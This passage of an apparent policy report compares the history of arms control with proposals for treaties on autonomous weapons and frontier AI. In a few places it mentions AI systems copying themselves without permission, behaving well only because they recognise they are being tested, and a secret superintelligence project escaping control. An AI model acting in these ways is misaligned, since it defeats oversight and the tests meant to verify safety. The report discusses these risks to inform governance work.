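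More states voted for the resolution than support a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. The resolution calls for the CCW to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be binding. About 95 CCW members supported a treaty during the conference. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September that moving them to another body would divide states further. India and South Korea made much the same point. Any of these governments could have voted for the resolution without wanting to move negotiations out of the CCW.

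The Assembly could nevertheless open negotiations of its own by majority vote. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty in March 2013 at a UN conference that required consensus, the Assembly adopted the same text days later by 154 votes to 3. States could start from the experts' September elements, although they would need to add the duties those elements lack. An Assembly process would have more legitimacy than one led by a single country and would be open to every UN member. Opponents could try to weaken the text, but they could not veto it. The new Geneva mandate makes such negotiations harder to open in the short run, because any hesitant government can now say it wants to wait for 2028.

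A treaty without the United States, Russia, Israel and other large producers would not stop them from using autonomous weapons. It could still bind the armies of the states that joined, forbid their companies to supply parts or software for prohibited weapons, and make military cooperation between members and non-members more awkward. A rule against autonomous weapons that target people seems the most promising, because campaigners could explain it easily and armies could keep their missile defences and many anti-tank weapons.

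Even that would be harder to sustain than the ban on mines. A government can count its mines and destroy them in front of observers, but a software update the night before a battle could turn a permitted drone into one that hunts people. States on Russia's border would also ask why they should give up such drones while Russia keeps them. The departures from the landmine treaty suggest that some would refuse to join, or leave when they felt in danger.

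### The summits on responsible military AI

Governments also have a voluntary alternative, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The summits also cover systems other than autonomous weapons, such as software that recommends targets to an officer. This software falls outside the Geneva definition as long as the officer decides whether to fire, but it may matter more than autonomous weapons at present, because an army can use it to approve strikes far faster than people could plan them.

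About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Removing the legal obligation was evidently not enough to keep the support of the largest military powers. They have preferred to deal with each other, as in the unwritten understanding on human control that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. The United States cited those talks with Xi during the Geneva conference and remained unwilling to accept a binding treaty.

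## What arms control agreements show

Twelve years of talks in Geneva have produced no binding limit on autonomous weapons. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear, biological and chemical weapons while each was preparing for war with the other. A treaty between the United States and China on frontier AI would have to overcome the same kind of distrust.

| Agreement | Signed | In force | How states checked it | Outcome |
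|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | No agreed text | November 1958 to September 1961 | Each side's own detectors | Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Partial Test Ban | August 1963 | October 1963 | Each side's own detectors | Less fallout, but testing moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | IAEA inspections | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | March 1975 | No inspections | Large secret Soviet programme |
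| SALT I missile limits | May 1972 | October 1972 | Satellites | Fewer new launchers, more warheads |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | Inspections | Removed a class of missiles, ended in 2019 |
| US-Soviet chemical accord | June 1990 | Never | Planned inspections | Overtaken by the global ban |
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | Inspections and data exchange | Large cuts, expired in 2009 |
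| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | International inspectors | Declared stocks destroyed by 2023, some use since |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | Up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026 |

### Stopping nuclear tests

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash, and one of them died. Scientists later found fallout in milk and children's teeth thousands of kilometres from any test site, and voters began pressing their governments to stop the tests.

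The first step towards a nuclear test ban was voluntary. In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a large series of tests and then announced that it would stop testing. That summer, scientists from both sides agreed in Geneva that a network of about 170 monitoring stations could detect most tests. The United States and Britain offered to suspend their tests while diplomats negotiated a treaty, and by early November all three countries had stopped.

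The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted almost three years without inspections. Meanwhile the treaty talks stalled. New American data suggested that a small underground explosion was harder to tell from an earthquake than scientists had thought, and the Soviet government regarded the inspections that the United States wanted as spying. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a series so large that it must have prepared for months while the moratorium still held. A voluntary pause in training frontier AI would have the same weakness, because a lab could respect it while buying chips and preparing data for the next run.

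After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. In July 1963 they left underground tests out of the ban and agreed on the rest in less than two weeks. Each side could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from outside the other's borders, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty needed no inspectors. Fallout declined sharply. But France and China did not join, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place underground after the treaty was signed.

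### Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

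The superpowers later found common ground in their fear that other countries would get nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s, and China tested one the next year. Less demanding steps had already prepared the way for a treaty. The IAEA had started work in 1957, promoting civilian nuclear power and checking that states did not divert it to weapons. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force a little over eight years after the resolution. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread. It did not require either of them to give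 up any weapons, although both promised to negotiate on disarmament.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's records, seal containers and install cameras. They plan their visits around how much material a bomb needs, about 8 kilograms of plutonium, and how quickly a state could turn that material into a bomb. They therefore check separated plutonium far more often than the low-enriched uranium that fuels power stations.

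This system works much better at declared sites than at hidden ones. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. Since 1997 states have been able to accept a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty in 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declaration. It reversed that decision, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that many members do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea has kept its weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Nine nuclear-armed states is still far fewer than Kennedy feared, though American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan are probably part of the reason.

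### American and Russian limits on nuclear arms

By the late 1960s the superpowers could destroy each other, and an unlimited arms race would have cost them a great deal without making either much safer. Talks on a freeze had failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969, produced the SALT I agreements within three years. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to spy satellites, which by then allowed each side to count the other's missile silos without its permission.

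SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not detect. The United States and the Soviet Union both fitted missiles with several warheads each, and the number of warheads they could launch rose steeply during the 1970s. A limit on AI chips could fail in a similar way if labs learned to train equally dangerous models with fewer chips.

Satellites could not track the smaller, mobile missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. American officials later decided that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the United States asked for access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether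 a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership had concluded that inspections would embarrass its generals more than weaken its forces. Under the treaty, the two countries destroyed about 2,700 missiles.

The think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the United States is reluctant to act on treaty violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. The United States has also left a treaty for reasons other than a violation. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences because he wanted to build defences against countries other than Russia.

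Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals followed START I, which was signed in 1991. New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and they never resumed after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and expired on 5 February 2026.

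Russia had offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without inspections. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. After the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, so the limits are now voluntary rather than binding.

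Washington objected that New START left out shorter-range, tactical nuclear weapons, of which Russia has more, and did not include China, whose arsenal is growing. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents had separately promised to withdraw most of their tactical weapons, but without verification, so Washington has never been sure how many Russia kept. China says the two larger nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. At their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A two-country AI agreement could face the same problem if a third country caught up.

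### A ban without inspections

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought them of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that poorer states could copy them cheaply. Britain had already proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, on which talks were stuck, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention less than three years after Nixon's decision. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, but allows work on the same germs for peaceful purposes such as vaccines.

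The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention were quick partly because they left out inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, Moscow set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

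No member has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Finke. That is weak evidence of success, because a state that can cheat in secret has no reason to leave. Governments spent six years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and company secrets at risk.

### A ban with inspections of private industry

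A 1925 agreement banned the use of chemical weapons but let states keep stockpiles, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and then against its own Kurdish citizens, killing thousands in the town of Halabja in 1988. The attacks gave new urgency to talks on a full ban, under way in Geneva since 1980.

By then several governments were coordinating voluntary controls on chemical exports. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to exchange data on their chemical weapons stocks and allow trial visits. In June 1990 they signed an accord to stop production and cut their stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each, with inspections. The accord never entered into force, because the global convention overtook it before the two sides had settled the inspection details. It was still useful because it committed the owners of the two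 largest stockpiles to destroying most of their weapons and seeking a global ban.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest of these cases to AI, because inspectors had to enter private factories that make ordinary products from chemicals with military uses. Chemical companies helped design the rules and hosted trial inspections. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at any site, but once the Soviet Union accepted the idea, the United States began asking for weaker inspections, much as it had over the INF Treaty. The compromise was "managed access", which lets a plant cover equipment or switch off screens while inspectors look for evidence of banned production.

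The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Undeclared stocks have been harder to deal with. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and UN and OPCW investigators found that its government used sarin again in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site, but they did not use this power for more than two decades, probably because a failed search would embarrass the accuser and lead the accused state to demand an inspection in return.

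### Why arms control is rare

States could save enormous sums by agreeing not to arm, but such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a government could always prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors. They ask why governments refuse to do so.

Arms control inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to a military base, for example, may reveal how to attack it. Any agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

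In a simplified form of their model, S is what the two sides gain together from an agreement. A secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. Success would leave the cheat better off by G than being caught would. If it has not succeeded yet, the other side detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating when

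[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The right-hand side is what a party expects to gain by trying to cheat. The left-hand side is the most the other party can offer for compliance, weighted by the chance that cheating becomes known, either because it is detected or because the new weapon appears.

With the invented values S = 10, G = 50, λ = 0.1 and k = 1, the chance of detection must be at least 33%. This minimum rises to 89% if the new weapon is twice as valuable to the cheat (G = 100), and to 88% if G stays at 50 but secret arming works twice as fast. If any monitoring with more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal too many secrets, only the first agreement is possible. If monitoring revealed no secrets, all three would be possible, however valuable the weapon.

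Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards. They did not limit military aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making them. Inspections might have detected such a switch, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its stocks had fallen. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein believed, with some reason, that the United States would use what the inspectors saw in his palaces to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

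The theory explains the failure of the 2001 biological inspection system well. It is less helpful with New START, where both countries had practised inspections for years and let the limits lapse anyway. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that governments must be open to a deal before the details of checking it matter. But they need not be on good terms. The SALT I agreements came during the Vietnam War, and the magazine War on the Rocks notes that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

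### The same problem in a data centre

A frontier data centre holds the model, the company's training methods, customers' data and perhaps military work. An inspector checking whether a lab was training a forbidden model might see all of these. Even counting chips could reveal a site's security systems, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), although checks built into the hardware might avoid some of this exposure.

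AI is a hard case for arms control on most of the features that Coe and Vaynman identify. They expect monitoring to be most intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian technology. Like a battleship, a large data centre is hard to hide, because satellites can find it by its size and cooling equipment. But a satellite can't tell whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. The United States and China could therefore rely mostly on outside monitoring to check a rule on where the largest data centres are located, but they would need each other's cooperation to check a rule on training.

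Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier in a state with a free press and at sites owned by civilian firms. That describes the United States better than China, although some American labs also work for the military. A neutral inspectorate could help if it reported only whether a state was complying, but both governments would have to trust it. The UN's inspections in Iraq set a poor precedent, because the United States reportedly used them for spying.

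Katzke and Futerman apply this argument to AI and conclude that general arms control for it is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about limits on superintelligence, which they think could survive imperfect monitoring. Under the formula, this could happen if a government believes that a secret superintelligence project would probably escape the government's control, because it would then have less to gain from cheating. With G at 20 in the first example, the agreement would hold without any monitoring. But this works only if both governments believe in the danger, and inspectors cannot verify what a government believes.

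### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas companies build frontier AI. Factories, hospitals and armies can all use the same model, so states have much more to lose by restricting it than by restricting nuclear weapons. The chemical and biological weapons treaties are better guides for AI than the nuclear ones because they ban work for hostile purposes but allow civilian industry to continue. Such rules depend on establishing what the work is for, and a lab improving a model's hacking skills could say that it was testing its own defences.

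Unlike a bomb, an AI model can also be copied, so a thief can run a stolen model in as many places as they have chips for. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, inspectors have nothing left to seal or dismantle. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute, accept that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. AI is also harder to measure. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical quantities that experts on both sides can check, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it occurs.

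The speed of AI development may be the most serious difference. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause between a leading country and one six months behind. If the follower secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, which gives the leader time to find out and respond. But chips keep improving and accumulating during the pause, so if compute doubles every six months, the catch-up time falls to 5.7 months after two years. As that time shrinks, deterring a secret restart requires more monitoring. In the main example, the monitoring needed costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

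These dates depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more robust, provided compute keeps growing. Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets it exposes, and counting those would shorten the agreement further. Uranium does not become easier to turn into a bomb every six months, so the nuclear treaties had no equivalent problem on this scale.

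AI is easier to control than most of these weapons in one respect. Advanced chips are physical objects that a few firms make, using machines from even fewer suppliers, so governments could count them at the factory and record who bought them. But chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. A limit based on chips would also need regular revision, because better methods reduce the compute required for a given ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving this task to an expert panel.

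### How researchers use the comparison

Most of the researchers Hatz reviews do not propose copying the nuclear treaties. Some borrow ideas such as deterrence to describe the rivalry between states, often to show where AI differs. Others use failures such as the Baruch Plan as warnings, or cite the plan as evidence that governments will consider radical proposals in a crisis. Scholars in the review tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI development as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but accept it for some military uses.

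Grace finds that the physicist Leó Szilárd had at best limited success in persuading colleagues to keep fission research secret before the Second World War. Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the American bomb project, so an AI lab should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve its lead. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can destroy the trust needed for cooperation.

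The idea of an "IAEA for AI" is also disputed. Critics cite the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of tracking software and the lack of any shared shock like the bombing of Hiroshima. Mauricio Baker (not the Baker cited elsewhere in this report) replies that verifying AI agreements might become no harder than verifying nuclear ones if states focused on chips and developed verification methods early. The disagreement is partly about what an AI agency would do, since counting chips in declared data centres resembles the IAEA's present work but judging whether a model is safe does not.

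Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ. This is convincing where the comparison provides warnings. But she included only works that drew on a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so her sample was less likely to include researchers who thought the comparison pointless.

### Lessons that survive the differences

Negotiators reached agreement fastest when they limited something that each side could already observe. For AI, that favours starting with large data centres and new chips, though neither measures danger perfectly. The warheads added after SALT I are a reason to include a way to revise the limits in the agreement from the beginning.

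Where outside observation is not enough to verify an agreement, the inspection method has to be ready before a political opportunity for the agreement arises. The INF sensor and managed access at chemical plants both let inspectors check a narrow point while most other information stayed hidden. Trial visits to an American and a Chinese data centre would be a modest way to develop similar methods for AI, and neither government would have to accept a limit first. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that budget cuts have left the US government less able to carry out a successor to New START, and the government would need similar staff expertise to build an AI inspectorate.

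The 1990 chemical weapons accord supports Baker's proposal to start small and let other states join later. It is a better model for AI than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the countries that wrote it accepted the largest cuts. The timetable is less encouraging, since the global convention took almost seven more years to enter into force and Gan estimates that an AI pause might not last two years.

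An unverified promise is most useful when cheating would be visible or bring little benefit. Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but not a biological weapons programme in a civilian laboratory. Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is much closer to the biological case, because satellites could not see whether an officer had approved a decision, and an army that skipped this approval would react faster in battle.

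## What a treaty on advanced AI would say

The most detailed draft rules for frontier AI come from researchers, campaigners and companies, because governments have not started to negotiate a treaty on it. The proposals differ mainly in what they would limit. A treaty could forbid certain uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. It could restrict how companies develop models, however they are later used. Or it could control chips and compute, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Limiting uses gives up the fewest benefits, but it would not stop a lab from building a dangerous model. Limiting chips takes effect much earlier, but it also hinders harmless work.

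### Red lines

In September 2025, as world leaders met at the UN in New York, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its more than 200 signatories, who included scientists and politicians, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The call did not list specific prohibitions, but its organisers gave examples. Some were uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, and others were behaviours of AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission.

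With less than four weeks left, governments have reached no such agreement and are not negotiating one. They have addressed parts of the subject in Trump and Xi's unwritten understanding on military AI, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the Norwegian-Finnish call. The red lines campaign may have helped put these ideas on the agenda, though this is hard to show.

A red line is harder to define than to endorse. For example, a treaty that forbade AI systems to copy themselves would have to distinguish ordinary computing, such as an agent starting ten more copies of itself at the request of a bank's engineer to clear a backlog, from an agent installing itself on a stranger's server. The call's signatories wanted the lines to be "operational", but left it to governments to make them so. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 partly solved the copying problem with a red line that covered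 only copying without explicit human approval.

### A ban on superintelligence

The most complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit AI models, chips and research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. They want to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades, but let people keep using existing models.

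Under Article I, states promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that, the draft relies mainly on its limits, and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

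| Type of training | Limit in operations | Rule above the limit | Time to reach it with 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 10²² | Needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ | Banned | 73 days |
| New model | 10²⁴ | Banned | 2 years |

States would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that labs often use for training. If the chips run at half that speed, which is realistic, the smallest cluster that must be registered, with 17 chips, would take about 23 months to perform 10²⁴ operations.

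Someone with a hidden cluster of 16 chips would need a long time to break the main ban. The limit on further training is weaker, because the same cluster could exceed it in under eleven weeks by training a model that anyone can download. The draft allows for this by letting officials lower the size at which clusters must be registered, perhaps to eight chips.

These times also hold only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, it would be a ninth as large, and 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in about 81 days. If this continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable.

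For this reason they would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Any training run above 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could exempt work on particular applications, such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but say they see no alternative.

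An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the treaty and decide by consensus. A technical body would handle the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, which would be much faster than an ordinary treaty amendment. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

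The United States and China would have great power over all other countries. A lab in Seoul that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would have to open its code and data to the technical body, then get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. South Korea would have no vote on the rules unless the council admitted it. Scher and colleagues reply that no AI treaty can work without these two countries, and that rules are easier to update when few states have to agree. They add that without a treaty, a company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a South Korean minister who doesn't expect that would see only a loss of independence.

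In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued against halting the development of superintelligence, because a halt would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail, and because the benefits of AI were too large to give up. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, hurt the industry and end the American lead. They reply that governments do not tolerate even a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology. That argument depends on the 10% figure, and a government that put the risk at one in a million would reasonably refuse to make these sacrifices.

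Some of the draft is also out of date a year after publication. Its limits on training assume that existing models are safe to use. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. A treaty signed now would probably need the wider controls that the draft was meant to avoid.

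Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. They propose working towards it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Talks between the United States and China are roughly at that first stage now.

### Permission instead of prohibition

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Like the ban, it would apply to models above a compute threshold, but it would subject them to audits instead of prohibiting them. Auditors would examine the model, the lab's security against theft and how the lab manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. A lab that passed could train a model of any size, so the world would lose far fewer of AI's benefits than under the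 ban.

The treaty would work only if auditors could recognise a dangerous model, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this well. A small change in the wording of a test can change the result, and Britain's institute has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that passing a test of dangerous skills does not prove a model is dangerous, although a model that fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be no help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti recommends designing tests whose results would persuade a sceptical minister. The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe.

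Scholefield and colleagues respond to these weaknesses by combining several kinds of audit, so that strong security can partly make up for an uncertain test, and by allowing the rules to be revised as the science improves. This makes sense for risks that auditors know about, but it is less reassuring if models behave well because they recognise that they are being tested, a problem Pachocki expects to get worse.

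The power to pause would be a large change for the institutes, which now rely on labs to give them access. Each government would have to give its own institute that power by law, and the members would have to agree on when to use it. The draft ban avoids the second problem at its upper limit, because an inspector only has to count operations.

### An agency for AI

In the same 2023 post, Altman and colleagues suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. This agency would inspect projects above a certain level of ability or compute, require audits and restrict how companies deployed their systems. In June 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*.

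States would still need a treaty to give an agency its powers and decide what it checks. Counting chips would resemble the work of nuclear inspectors, but judging models would raise the same problems as the audits in the conditional treaty. Altman and colleagues wanted the agency to deal only with the gravest risks and to let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. That would keep the agency's job manageable, but inspectors would still need a way to recognise a grave risk.

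Other proposals would have an international body develop the most powerful models. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil propose reserving all training above 10²⁴ operations for a Multinational AGI Consortium. Tolga Bilge proposes a joint laboratory for models trained with more than 10²³ operations and a ban on any above 2.5 × 10²⁵. These plans are closer to the failed Baruch Plan for nuclear technology than to the International Atomic Energy Agency that followed it.

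A single laboratory could end the race between companies, but whoever controlled it would control the most powerful AI in the world. Finke acknowledges that such a project could become powerful compared with any one of its members and would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation. Finke sees an advantage in letting members decide together how fast to develop AI and how much to spend on safety.

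Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a less centralised agency in 2023. It would certify countries instead of labs, by checking that each government regulates its AI companies properly. Members would restrict AI-related trade with countries that failed. Aviation is partly regulated this way. National regulators would still inspect the companies, which makes the plan easier to accept. But the agency would have to be willing to fail the United States or China, and other members would have to restrict this trade with them.

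### Compute or capability

All these plans need a rule for deciding which models they cover. Most use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because a lab knows the rough figure before it starts and few companies make the chips. Scholefield and colleagues describe a compute threshold as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

Proposed treaty thresholds for the computation used to train a model range from 10²¹ operations, in a plan by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. They differ by a factor of ten thousand because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that pose systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶.

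Any fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If training efficiency tripled each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations set in late 2023 would have had to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ by late 2026 to cover equally capable models. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Biden's order would have missed those models even if it were still in force. Miotti and Wasil would have treaty members review the threshold at least once a year, while the researchers Heim and Koessler want a review as often as every couple of months. Diplomats rarely work that fast, so the decision would probably have to go to a technical body.

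A capability threshold is more direct than a threshold on training compute, since people worry about what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Finke adds that nobody has yet defined levels of ability that a lab could not game.

A model's abilities are difficult to measure even after training. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of METR, an American research group that estimates the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. If a treaty imposed extra duties at 24 hours, the company could cite the 12-hour estimate to argue that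 the model was exempt, while inspectors could respond that the range extended well above the threshold.

### Perplexity, and Anthropic's reply

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting an AI system to act as people intend) well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He also wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

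Pachocki's November essay proposed a measure for such standards. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each small piece of text, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece. If it gave the correct ones the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A lower score means better prediction, and a model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one half would score 0.69. On text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later OpenAI model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further powerful and unpredictable abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

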